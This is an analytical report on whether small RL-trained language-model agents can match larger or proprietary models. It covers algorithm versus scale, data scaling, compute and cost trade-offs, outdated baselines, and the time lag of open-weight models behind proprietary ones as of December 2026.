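The value of extra parameters also depends on how well the training works. Xi and colleagues trained both sizes of model with two algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE++, in TextCraft, BabyAI and search. These are the average success rates over the three:

| Algorithm | 3B | 7B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1% | 60.5% | 23.4 points |
| GRPO | 64.7% | 69.7% | 5.0 points |

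The larger model is much better than the smaller one when both are trained with REINFORCE++, the weaker algorithm, but only slightly better when both are trained with GRPO. The small model trained with GRPO also beats the large one trained with REINFORCE++, from which Xi and colleagues infer that the algorithm matters more than scale. The small model leads in all three environments, but only by two tasks out of 100 in TextCraft, eight out of 90 in BabyAI and seven questions out of 400 in search. None of these leads is statistically significant on its own. The larger model is also little more than twice the size of the smaller one, so the comparison can't show the effect of a tenfold increase. The data also contain a discrepancy, as the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model scores 83% in TextCraft here and 89% in the main results.

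Training variety matters at every model size tested so far. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents improved fastest with more environments, less quickly with more tasks, and slowest with more trajectories. This order held in all 21 settings, which covered several model sizes and families. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted exponents were 0.38 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for trajectories, where a higher exponent means faster improvement. A team choosing between a larger model and more training therefore also has to choose whether to add environments, tasks or trajectories.

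The best size may itself depend on the training budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the optimal model size follows a power law,

N* = *a* · C^*b*,

where C is the computation spent on training and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the experiments. The optimal size rises with the budget. If language-model agents follow a similar law, a small model could be the right choice for a small budget and the wrong one for a large budget, and "training or size" would have no general answer.

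### Parameters, running costs and training costs

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it needs to run. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 about 37 billion of its 671 billion. The computation per token depends mostly on the active parameters, while the memory a model needs depends on the total. Both models outscore Llama-3.1-70B in AgentGym-RL while using fewer parameters per token.

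An agent with more parameters can need less computation. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes phone agents built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It does less than half as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, but its weights take up five times as much memory. Total computation also depends on how many tokens the agent reads and writes, so a small model that takes twice as many turns loses part of its advantage.

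Parameter count also doesn't show how much hardware and computing time training requires. The BlueLM-GUI team first trained its model on 15 billion tokens with 64 graphics processors (GPUs). The reinforcement learning then used 32 GPUs and hundreds of real phones and Android emulators, with 64 attempts in each round. Bai and colleagues' system for WebGym collects 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes with 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs and 128 ordinary processors. At that rate of 150 attempts per GPU-hour, collecting the roughly 36,000 attempts in their training would take about 240 GPU-hours, not including the updates to the model. A 72-billion-parameter model without experts would need about ten times as much arithmetic per token, which probably explains why so few papers fill the missing cell.

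### When a small specialist pays

If a small agent does a single repetitive job well enough, a firm can run it on its own machines, keep its data there, and avoid unannounced changes to the model. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Using a small model saves money, but open weights alone don't make a model cheap. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that these prices match those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and are half those of Claude Opus 5.5.

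Suppose an agent reads 5,000 tokens and writes 300 on each turn of a 13-turn web task, which is about the average length in WebGym. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the task costs about 17 cents. A small agent costs about 2 cents per attempt at WebGym's rate of 150 attempts per GPU-hour, assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference.

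The saving also depends on keeping the GPU busy. If the firm rents it around the clock for only 150 tasks a day, each task costs 48 cents and the large model is cheaper. Failures matter too. Let *c* be the cost per task, *p* the success rate and *L* the loss from each failure. If the large model is more reliable, the small agent is still the better choice when

L < (c_large − c_small) / (p_large − p_small).

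If a small agent saves 15 cents per task but its success rate is 5 percentage points lower, it saves money only when each additional failure costs less than $3. It would suit a firm that collects product descriptions and can retry a failed page. It would be a bad choice for placing orders, where one mistake could cost more than hundreds of successful runs save. The firm also has to recover the cost of training the agent, and retrain it when the website changes.

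### Which proprietary model, and how old?

Proprietary models vary widely in ability. In AgentRL's tests, the average scores of the eight proprietary models range from 39.6% for GPT-4o to 58.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking. A paper that compared its model only with GPT-4o could report a lead nearly 19 points larger than if it had also included Claude.

A recent model may be a weak baseline on a particular test. On AgentRL's operating-system tasks, GPT-5 scores 34.5%, less than the older GPT-4o and o4-mini. The trained 32-billion-parameter agent beats GPT-5 by 17 points there, but that doesn't show it has caught up with proprietary models, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, which is about six months older than GPT-5, scores slightly higher than the agent. Across all the tasks, AgentRL's 3-billion-parameter agent averages 60.0%, about the same as the 60.3% average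 of the best proprietary score on each task, and the 32-billion-parameter agent leads that average by 10 points. Choosing the best of eight scores on each task favours the proprietary side a little, so the larger agent's lead is a strong result for these tasks.

Baselines also become outdated quickly. When the first version of AgentGym-RL came out in September 2025, the strongest model it was compared with, o3, was five months old, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores about 7 points higher than o3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5. By the time of the conference that month, a claim to match o3 referred to a model about 15 points behind OpenAI's latest.

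The pace hasn't slowed since. In October 2026, the leaders on the same index scored 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on a single game can rise even faster. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all in Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An agent trained to match the frontier at the start of that period would have been far behind by the end.

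A claim that an agent "matches proprietary models" may stop being true when newer models come out. Researchers can't rerun every test each time, but they can avoid this problem by stating the name and date of the model they compared against, as in "matches o3 from April 2025 in BabyAI."

### The general gap in December 2026

Estimates of the overall gap between open and proprietary models usually measure it in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index designed to compare models over several years. He then finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached that score:

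lag = today − first day a proprietary model scored at least as high.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counts only public models, so the lag behind companies' strongest internal models is probably longer.

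The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, compares models on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading proprietary models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and the 6-7 month estimate predates the release of Kimi's weights.

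Other measurements suggest that the gap depends on the kind of test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind Anthropic's models on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. This may be because developers of open models have trained more heavily on material resembling the public tests, but the difference doesn't prove that, since the private tests may also cover harder skills.

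These figures don't conflict with a 7-billion-parameter agent beating o3 in SciWorld, because they describe different models and tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reports particularly large improvements on tasks that require repeated coding, tool use and debugging. Developers at the open frontier thus combine size with further training.

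An index also averages over many skills, while a specialist needs only one. On an index of 20 equally weighted tests, a 15-point lead on one test would raise the average by only 0.75 points, and the specialist would probably lose on most of the other 19. A firm can also infer very little from a three-month lag on the index about whether a small agent could learn to use its order form.

A paper could apply Raschka's method to a single environment by giving the date on which a proprietary model first reached its agent's score there. This would make results for small agents easier to interpret than reporting that they beat GPT-4o. On Online-Mind2Web, for instance, proprietary models probably passed the score of Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent between OpenAI's Operator in early 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Finding a precise date would require running the older models again with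 the same judge.
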